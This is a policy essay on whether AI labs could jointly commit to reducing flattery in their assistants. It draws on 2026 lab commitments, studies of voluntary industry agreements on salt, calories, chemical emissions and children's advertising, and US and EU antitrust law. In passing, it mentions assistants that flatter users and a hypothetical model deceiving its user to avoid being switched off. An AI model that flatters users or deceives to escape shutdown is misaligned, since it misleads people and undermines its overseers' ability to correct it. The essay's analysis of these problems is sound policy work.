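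Dario Amodei went further later that month, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Besides the access for outside evaluators, which Altman promised within a day to match, he proposed common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies and, where possible, agreements with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down*), but that didn't commit xAI to anything. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that all of them use, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

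The promises on evaluators led to action. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each within an agreed scope. This is evidence that one lab's public commitment can lead a rival to make a similar one without a contract. But OpenAI gave up little by following, because outside evaluators don't slow a lab's work much and can make its safety claims more believable.

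Anthropic then postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

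No rule required the delay, because nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. So a lab can withdraw a promise and still behave carefully. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay lasted six weeks, and whether that counts as extended is debatable.

Anthropic's rivals responded much less to the training delay than to the evaluators. In the first few days after Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, none appears to have postponed a training run in response. A few days is little time to change such a plan, so a rival may still follow.

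Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's announcement a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. His group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The postponement can be much shorter than the training delay because a lab can keep improving its methods while a training run waits, and because its rivals carry on. The estimate covers only one lab's delay, so it doesn't show what would happen if every leading lab waited six weeks.

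Investors don't seem to have been alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic was publicly traded by then, and its share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors will punish any lab that slows down.

### Was competition the cause?

Labs often blame competition when they weaken a promise, which is convenient because it makes the decision look forced. Some of these promises would have been hard to keep even without rivals. Anthropic never properly defined its ASL-4 safeguards, and its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed some of the thresholds it did define. An agreement on product direction could avoid some of these problems by setting limits on things that testers can already measure, such as how much a model's verdict changes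 depending on who is asking.

Labs also change their minds about risks. Anthropic's decision to leave insiders out of its security standard, and OpenAI's to stop tracking persuasion, may both reflect honest judgements that the dangers were smaller than they had thought. Both judgements were also convenient for the companies, which is a reason for some suspicion. But beliefs can also shift towards greater concern. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI had advanced much faster since the summer than before.

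Government pressure is hard to separate from competition, because governments both regulate labs and buy from them. Google dropped its weapons pledge two weeks after President Trump took office, when it had reason to want both defence contracts and good relations with the new administration. Anthropic listed the political climate among its reasons for giving up its promise to pause. Yet in early 2026 it stood firm in a dispute with the Department of War over limits on military uses of Claude. Mowshowitz concluded from this that a stand a lab takes now deserves more confidence than a promise to take one later.

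Competition can affect a promise even when no rival has pulled ahead. Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it gave up its promise to pause, but it described a fear of falling behind. A smaller part of Amodei's November announcement may be the best evidence of how much that fear matters. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to improve future models, but Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every leading lab. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

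Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days on its own, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the time it wants everyone to wait together. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since Anthropic described the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step. But the difference suggests that a lab might accept much stricter terms if its rivals had to accept them too.

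## What happened when other industries agreed to change their products?

Food and chemical companies have made joint promises about their products for decades, so researchers have had time to check the results. Broadcasters and carmakers have made such agreements too, but theirs are better known for raising competition-law problems. None of these companies made anything like an AI assistant, so the evidence applies to AI labs only by analogy.

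Products change whether or not companies agree to change them, so a fair evaluation has to compare an agreement's members with other companies or with their own trend before it.

### Salt in British food

Salt may be the closest parallel to flattery. It is cheap, people like it, and its harm builds up slowly. If only one manufacturer cuts salt, it risks losing customers to rivals that sell saltier food.

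In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), an independent government body, set out to reduce the average Briton's salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. It consulted the industry, then published salt targets for 85 kinds of food. The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies missed them. The agency tracked the salt in products and measured people's intake by testing their urine.

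*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that salt levels fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011. Average salt intake had fallen to 8.1 grams a day by 2011, according to The Independent. This drop was only 40% of the planned reduction, and some of it may be due to the agency's campaign to persuade people to eat less salt.

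In 2011 a new government introduced a looser arrangement, the Public Health Responsibility Deal. It kept the existing targets for 2012 but let companies set the later ones. Companies also reported their own progress, sometimes with a written update instead of figures. About 60% of retailers and manufacturers promised further salt cuts.

Salt intake kept falling after 2010, but only about half as fast. Men's daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year from 2003 to 2010 and by 0.11 grams a year from 2011 to 2014. Among women, the annual fall slowed from 0.12 grams to 0.07. For men, the difference over three years adds up to about a quarter of a gram a day, or a twentieth of a teaspoon. That is small for one person, but a 2019 evaluation estimated that the slowdown had led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke across England by 2018.

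The evaluation had no comparison country and only two urine surveys after the change. The evaluators also assumed that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate. Alun Hughes of University College London called this assumption plausible but "impossible to verify" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*. Another expert, Tom Sanders, suggested that progress had stalled partly because many people find unsalted food unpalatable. When the evaluators instead assumed that the decline would have slowed anyway, their estimate fell to 6,100 cases.

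By 2013, 46% of the industry's salt pledges involved changing recipes, but a separate evaluation concluded that the deal had prompted none of those changes.

### The American calorie pledge

Sixteen large American food manufacturers pledged through the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation to sell 1 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. Researchers at the University of North Carolina checked the results. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which funded their work, was also a partner in the pledge, but it appointed independent experts to review the researchers' methods.

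The companies beat both targets. Partnership for Healthier America's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation* reports a reduction of 6.4 trillion calories, more than four times the 2015 goal. The Partnership gave the companies an award.

They also did better than their competitors in a simple comparison. Between 2007 and 2012, sales of their products fell by 78 calories per person per day, while sales of other name brands fell by 11, according to a review by Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues (2025), *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*.

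In *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, Ng and Popkin (2014) estimated how much sales would have fallen without the pledge. They studied the packaged food that households with children bought from 2000 to 2012, and compared later purchases with the trend before 2008, adjusting for the recession, food prices and changes in the population. Purchases of the sixteen companies' products had already been falling, and after 2007 they fell by less than expected. Purchases of other brands fell by more than expected. If the companies' sales had followed the earlier trend, each person would have bought 42 fewer calories a day from them in 2012 than they did.

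Members can cut more than their rivals and still do worse than expected. Suppose the calories members sold were falling by 20 a year before a pledge and by 15 a year after it, while the calories rivals sold were flat before the pledge and fell by 2 a year after it. Members would still be cutting far more than rivals, but more slowly than before the pledge, even though rivals had started to cut.

The companies also counted reductions from 2007, two years before they launched the pledge. Ng and Popkin's 42 calories may overstate the shortfall, since trends don't continue forever, but their results give no sign that the pledge sped up the reductions.

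Walmart had a similar result without an agreement. After it started a healthier-food initiative in 2011, its customers' purchases became healthier, but no faster than expected from the earlier trend, according to the Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation's Marketplace Pledge*.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's agreement covered how companies make their products, so it is less like an agreement on what products are for. But it is unusually well studied, because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they have signed the agreement.

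In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme set out more than 100 management practices but required no particular level of emissions. Each company set its own goals and graded its own progress. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

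In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what was typical for a plant of its size and type. Members started out dirtier than similar non-members and then improved more slowly, although the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

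The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. A later analysis of 3,278 plants, designed to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't, estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

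### Why poor performers join

The problem may have been what economists call adverse selection, which happens when an offer mostly attracts the people or companies that others would least want to accept it. Health insurance, for example, appeals most to people who expect to be ill. A voluntary programme can work the same way if it gives every member the same good reputation and outsiders can't tell the members apart. The worst polluters gain the most from that reputation, while clean companies may stay out to avoid being associated with them.

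Moral hazard is a separate problem that arises after a company joins, because a company that feels protected from criticism has less reason to improve. Responsible Care seems to have offered such protection. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others once the programme existed.

The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first appears. Companies had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in the trade association, and many had belonged for years, so the dirtier ones may have joined for other reasons. King and Lenox found no surge in dirty companies joining after 1990, or in clean ones leaving. They also acknowledged that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

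Members did better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that participation reduced accidents at members' plants. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Flattery is more like pollution, since most of the harm falls on the user.

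An agreement between AI labs could attract the wrong members if it gave them only a badge. A lab with an especially flattering assistant would have the most to gain from signing, but it would gain much less if each member's test results were also published.

### What certification changed

After criticism from researchers and others, the association replaced Responsible Care's codes with a management system in 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member also had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor, which was roughly what King and Lenox had hoped for.

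Third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions from chemical plants in a voluntary program, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which compared them with other chemical plants before and after certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, though serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

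The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but a company can have an excellent system and still set modest goals. The White House Accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness, because its outside auditors will check whether the labs' internal controls work. To find out whether an assistant flatters its users, an auditor would have to test the assistant itself.

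### Food advertising to children

In 2006 American food companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative to shift advertising to children towards healthier products. Twenty large companies belonged to it by 2022. Some promised not to advertise to young children at all, and the rest promised to show them ads only for products that met the initiative's nutrition criteria.

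The industry wrote every version of the criteria. At first each company used its own, but in 2014 the companies adopted shared criteria with separate limits for each type of food, which they tightened in 2020.

Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, checked what the companies advertised on children's television channels in 2021. The companies kept almost entirely to the letter of their promise, since 99.8% of the members' advertisements that children saw were for brands on the approved list.

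But members could still choose which approved foods to advertise. Yogurts made up 53% of the approved foods but only 2% of the food and drink advertisements children saw, while cereals made up 13% of the foods and 43% of the advertisements. Members also put milk on the list but didn't advertise it on these channels. The typical approved cereal was about 31% sugar by weight in 2017, and still was after the criteria became stricter.

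Jensen and colleagues also gave each food a nutrition score from 0 to 100, using the method British regulators use to decide what companies may advertise to children. A food that scores 62 or less fails. The approved foods that companies didn't advertise had a median score of 72, and the ones they did advertise had a median of 47. So the typical advertised food would have failed the British test even though it met the industry's standard.

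The promise also covered only media aimed at children. In 2017, fewer than half of the members' advertisements that children saw across all television were for approved products.

Approved yogurts and snacks became less sugary between 2017 and 2020. The initiative may also have prevented worse advertising, but Jensen and colleagues had no comparison group to show what companies would have advertised without it. Even so, the companies kept their promise almost perfectly while mostly advertising unhealthy food, and AI labs that wrote their own test for flattery could similarly pass it with models that still flatter users.

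### Comparing the cases

The table compares the agreements on five points. The entries on the threat of regulation and the cost to members are judgements. The calorie pledge's market share comes from McVean's *Households With Kids Ate Less Junk Food in 2012 Than ’07*.

| Agreement | Measurable goal | Outside monitoring | Threat of regulation | Market coverage | Cost to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
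| FSA salt targets | Yes, for 85 kinds of food | Yes, by the agency | Strong | Wide | Moderate |
| Responsibility Deal (salt) | For some pledges | Weak | Weak | About 60% of firms promised further cuts | Low |
| Calorie pledge | Yes, total calories sold | Yes, by academics | Weak | About a third of calories | Low |
| Responsible Care | No required emissions level | None at first, audits from 2005 | Moderate | Most output, about a tenth of firms | Low |
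| Children's advertising | Yes, by industry criteria | By academics | Weak | 79% of food ads seen on children's channels | Low |

The FSA's salt targets are the only clear success in the table. They were also the only commitments that the companies didn't write themselves, and they came with the strongest threat of regulation. But one case isn't enough to tell which of their features mattered most.

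These examples mainly show what isn't enough to make an agreement work. The calorie pledge had a precise goal and independent evaluators, but its members did no better than their earlier trend predicted. The advertising initiative covered most of its market, but children still saw more advertisements for cereal than for any other kind of food or drink. In both cases, the companies had chosen terms they could easily meet.

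Other food agreements have a similarly uneven record. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of seven partnerships in four countries and found mixed evidence on whether the partnerships reduced the salt in products or the calories people bought. A common criticism was that partnerships added little to what companies were already doing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI products change much faster than food. The FSA gave manufacturers four years to meet its 2006 targets, and the last two urine surveys were three years apart. A lab that updates its assistant every month would release 36 versions between two such surveys. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o within three days of releasing it. Testers can also work faster, because they can question a new model the day it comes out, but one test a year would tell them very little.

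The results that matter are also harder to measure for AI assistants than for salt. Researchers can estimate how much salt people eat from urine tests, and doctors know roughly how salt affects blood pressure. Testers can measure how often an assistant flatters people, much as they can measure the salt in a loaf of bread, but they have no equivalent of the urine test to show whether millions of users now reason better.

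Evaluators would also struggle to work out what would have happened without an agreement. Ng and Popkin had eight years of purchase data from before the calorie pledge took effect, and King and Lenox had emissions data for both members and non-members. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. Nobody has a comparable record of flattery across AI models. Researchers can still build one by testing current assistants before any agreement starts, including those from labs unlikely to sign.

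New competitors are also a bigger threat in AI. A foreign food company needs space in British supermarkets to sell in Britain, and a chemical plant takes years to build and is hard to move out of a regulator's reach. But a companion app built on a Chinese open-weight model faces few such obstacles, and threatening the American labs with regulation would do little to stop it.

The small number of leading labs is an advantage. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators inspect each other's safety. The institute had fewer members than the chemical programme, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also report its findings to the government's nuclear regulator. It had done so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The leading AI labs, by contrast, compete fiercely,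 and no regulator can shut down an assistant for flattering its users.

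## Does competition law allow such an agreement?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, would probably let AI labs test their models together, publish the results and write a voluntary standard. It would probably not let them agree to withhold a feature that customers want or to give up advertising. No court appears to have ruled on any agreement between AI labs, so these judgements come from cases about engineers, dentists, broadcasters and carmakers.

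### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. According to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*, the issues courts most often have to settle include whether the companies agreed at all and how strictly to judge the agreement.

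A lab that acts alone doesn't breach section 1 of the Sherman Act. Anthropic could lawfully decide by itself to keep advertisements out of Claude, and OpenAI could lawfully copy it for its own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers accused telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down. It can be enough that one company proposes something and a rival accepts.

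Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. These are mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market. In Felstead's example, two labs try to avoid wasteful duplication by agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. Labs that divided up reasoning tools, with one building the fact-checker and another the forecaster, would run the same risk.

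Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The person suing must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the person suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

The penalties are large enough to make a lab's lawyers cautious. The government can prosecute the clearest breaches as crimes, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses. Suppose four labs together have 20 million American subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and a jury finds that an illegal agreement made the product worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $12 a year, or $240 million in total, so the labs would owe $720 million for each year of the agreement. The subscribers could collect the whole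 sum from any one of the labs.

### Why dropping a feature is a legal problem

Companies compete on quality as well as price. If the leading labs all promise to stop flattering people, a customer who wants flattery loses a choice that competition would have provided. The labs would answer that the choice is bad for people, and the Supreme Court has been hostile to that kind of answer.

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether that claim was true. It held that under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and the agreement cannot be defended on the ground that competition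 itself is harmful.

That is uncomfortably close to the argument for an agreement on flattery, that competition for users makes assistants worse. But the engineers' rule was about price, which courts treat most strictly. The Court also accepted that some ethical rules might be lawful because they promote competition, though it didn't specify which.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that the agreement protected the quality of care, because insurers would misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court held that refusing to compete over the services on offer can be as harmful as refusing to compete over price. It would not assume that customers would make unwise choices if they got the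 information they asked for. The Court weighed the agreement's effects instead of condemning it per se, but only briefly.

The labs' best argument comes from a later case about dentists. The California Dental Association restricted its members' advertisements about discounts and quality, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, condemned the restrictions after a quick look. In 1999 the Supreme Court ordered a fuller analysis, and the FTC eventually lost. The Court reasoned that patients find it hard to judge dentists, so limits on misleading claims might make competition work better.

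Users find it just as hard to judge an assistant's accuracy, so labs could argue that an agreement helps customers see what they are buying. This is a good defence of publishing test scores but a weaker one of removing an option, because a customer who has seen the scores can decide whether to accept the flattery.

### The broadcasters' code

The National Association of Broadcasters had a code that limited how many minutes of advertising its television members showed each hour and how often they interrupted programmes. It also stopped advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The Justice Department sued in 1979.

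In 1982 a federal judge in Washington held that the rule on unrelated products was illegal per se. The rule forced some companies to buy more airtime than they wanted, which was hardest on small advertisers. The judge declined to rule on the limits on minutes and interruptions without a trial, which never took place because the broadcasters settled later that year and abandoned the code.

The decision has limited authority because it came from a single trial judge and no higher court reviewed it. It also left open whether broadcasters could lawfully have agreed to show fewer advertisements, which is the part that resembles a promise by AI labs. But it shows that advertisers might object to such an agreement. The case depended on their interests, even though television viewers paid nothing and may well have liked the code.

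### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. If an agreement's object is plainly to restrict competition, the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect. This resembles the American per se rule, but European law lets companies try to justify any agreement. They must show that it brings real improvements, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable and that enough competition remains. The article also covers American labs that carry out an agreement in Europe. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

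The European Commission's July 2021 decision on car emissions is probably the most important precedent for agreements on product direction. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen sold diesel cars that used a fluid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Between 2009 and 2014 they coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go before a refill. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and assured each other that none would use it fully. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

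This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, but the companies settled, so no court tested the reasoning. The Commission also told them that it had no concerns about some of their cooperation, including a common design for the tank's filler neck, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software. By analogy, labs could probably share a citation format or testing software in Europe, but they could not agree that none of them would make its assistant more accurate than the others'.

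The carmakers had agreed on a maximum standard, whereas an agreement on epistemic support would usually set a minimum. A rule that models must pass a test for flattery leaves each lab free to do better than the test requires. But for users who enjoy flattery, the same rule limits how pleasing an assistant can be, so the labs would need to persuade the Commission that flattery is a defect.

In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement by European manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. The remaining machines were more expensive, but buyers would recover the difference through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost.

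The Dutch competition authority was less favourable to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised in better conditions. It found that consumers valued the improvements at 82 cents a kilo, while the chicken would cost €1.46 a kilo more. In a similar survey about flattery, users who prefer flattering answers might put a negative value on losing them. The labs would then have to justify their agreement by pointing to harm from flattery that users don't notice or that falls on other people.

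The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more favourable to standards. An agreement on a standard normally causes no problem if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The guidelines also give some protection to sustainability standards, even binding ones, provided that outsiders remain free to ignore them and participants remain free to exceed them. If such a standard significantly raises prices or reduces quality, the participants' combined market share must also be no more than 20%. The leading labs together would almost certainly exceed that share, so they would again have to show that less flattery doesn't mean lower quality.

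It's unclear whether helping people reason counts as sustainability. The guidelines define the term broadly and include a shift to healthier food among their examples, but they don't mention sound beliefs.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

The dispute of autumn 2026 was about the pace of AI development, but it shows how quickly a public understanding between labs can end up in court. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he wrote that the US government should mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them, and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

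*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California on 18 September. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of paying users across the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an order to stop. They argue that subscribers get less for their money when rivals hold back together, as *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports.

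The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. Using the request this way may discourage other labs from raising legal questions openly, which would be bad regardless of who wins the case.

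The companies have a reasonable defence. People can agree with an essay without promising to do what it proposes, and the four leaders left "slow" undefined. Anthropic later delayed a training run, with no sign that its rivals had promised to do the same. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence that the labs were in contact, but contact about safety isn't illegal in itself. Under *Twombly*, the subscribers must point to facts that suggest a real agreement before the case can go much further.

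No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, only 11 weeks after the subscribers filed the case.

A signed agreement on product direction would make part of such a lawsuit easier, because nobody would have to infer an agreement from essays and social media posts. The subscribers might find it harder to prove a loss, because they would have to persuade a jury that reducing flattery makes an assistant less valuable.

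The Buist plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust law since 1961, so rival labs could lawfully campaign together for a legal limit on flattery. Felstead points out that obeying such a requirement would not breach antitrust law either, although in the United States a law about what an assistant may say would probably face a free-speech challenge.

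Informal support from officials gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies said federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised it. So the White House accord doesn't guarantee that everything its signatories might discuss at their regular meetings is lawful.

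Labs can't count on sympathetic enforcers, either, given President Trump's threats and the FTC's investigations. Enforcement can also depend on the politics surrounding a product. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to accept stricter emissions limits, a deal the first Trump administration opposed. The department dropped the investigation the following year without bringing a case.

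### The exemption before Congress

An antitrust exemption shields specified cooperation between competitors from competition law. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress had enacted no such exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

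On 23 July Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill in the Senate, with a companion in the House. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models. The bill is modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Google is the only leading lab on the sponsors' list of supporters.

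The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about certain security risks, and agree to delay or limit an AI system to reduce those risks, provided they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had any other purpose.

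The companies' notices would stay secret, so users might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a product. The bill says that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but it doesn't repeat this for agreements to delay or limit AI. The requirement that such agreements have an exclusive security purpose may still rule out these practices. An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have sent the notices to the FTC as well and let it seek court orders against abuse.

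None of this would help labs agree on what their products are for. The bill covers theft by foreign powers, weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, AI that improves itself, and unauthorised access. It would cover a model that deceived its user to avoid being switched off, but not one that told its user a bad business plan was brilliant.

FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists the House bill's last action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

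Congress has once granted an antitrust exemption for agreements about the content of a product. In 1990 it gave the television industry three years to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence in programmes, and the three big networks published joint standards in December 1992. The exemption covered writing and distributing guidelines, but not boycotts. Labs that wanted to agree on epistemic support could reasonably ask for a similar exemption.

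### Would an exemption do more good than harm?

Felstead argues that the law should make more room for cooperation on safety. Most joint testing and sharing of incident reports would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, but a lab may avoid lawful cooperation because it fears years of litigation. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, has published a similar argument for the Senate bill. Felstead's proposals include new guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors without replacing it.

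Others think the companies are using safety as an excuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". There is good reason to worry that cooperation could entrench the largest firms. They can afford expensive tests, know their own products' strengths when they write the rules, and can use the rules against newcomers.

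In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, packed a meeting with new members to vote against adding plastic conduit to a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that the antitrust immunity for lobbying didn't cover this tactic.

An agreement to flatter people less could help companies that didn't sign, since it would leave them the customers who want flattery. It would threaten newcomers mainly if the signatories also arranged to keep them out, for example by persuading app stores to reject assistants without a certificate. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners* (1961), in which gas companies allegedly refused to supply gas for a heater that their trade association had not approved. The Court allowed the heater maker's antitrust claim to proceed. Courts have since become less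 strict about such boycotts, but the penalties most likely to keep companies in an agreement are still among the most likely to make it illegal.

A third view is that existing law is adequate. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI down. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and didn't say how many replied, so their answers don't measure what the profession thinks.

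One of the Chamber's experts also objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. If that is right, labs would have to defend a joint limit on flattery under the rule of reason by arguing that it improves competition.

A lab can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to say. Felstead suspects that labs haven't asked because they fear it would decline to say. Even a favourable answer covers only the department's present intentions, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In 2015 the department cleared a patent policy proposed by the IEEE, an engineering standards body. In 2020, under new leadership, it sent the IEEE a second letter criticising how people had used the 2015 one.

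For product direction, the view that existing law suffices seems mostly right about shared tests and open standards, where guidance would somewhat reassure cautious lawyers. It is less convincing about agreed limits on features, where the law itself is as much an obstacle as uncertainty about it. Only Congress or the courts can change the law.

### Six terms, from low to high risk

The ranking below is a judgement about American law, with European law in mind. It assumes that all the leading labs take part.

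| Term | Risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Low | Sharing unreleased plans, prices or launch dates |
| A shared benchmark | Low | A joint promise not to release models that score badly |
| Joint funding of a tool | Low to moderate | A promise not to build competing tools |
| An open standard | Low if voluntary, moderate if binding | Shutting rivals out of the process or the market |
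| A joint limit on features | High | No way for users to opt out |
| A common ban on advertising | Very high | Policing by the labs themselves |

Publishing results gives customers information without restricting what anyone sells. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy. A shared benchmark carries almost as little legal risk, provided each lab decides for itself how to respond to its score. If a low score obliged a lab to hold back a model, the benchmark would limit output.

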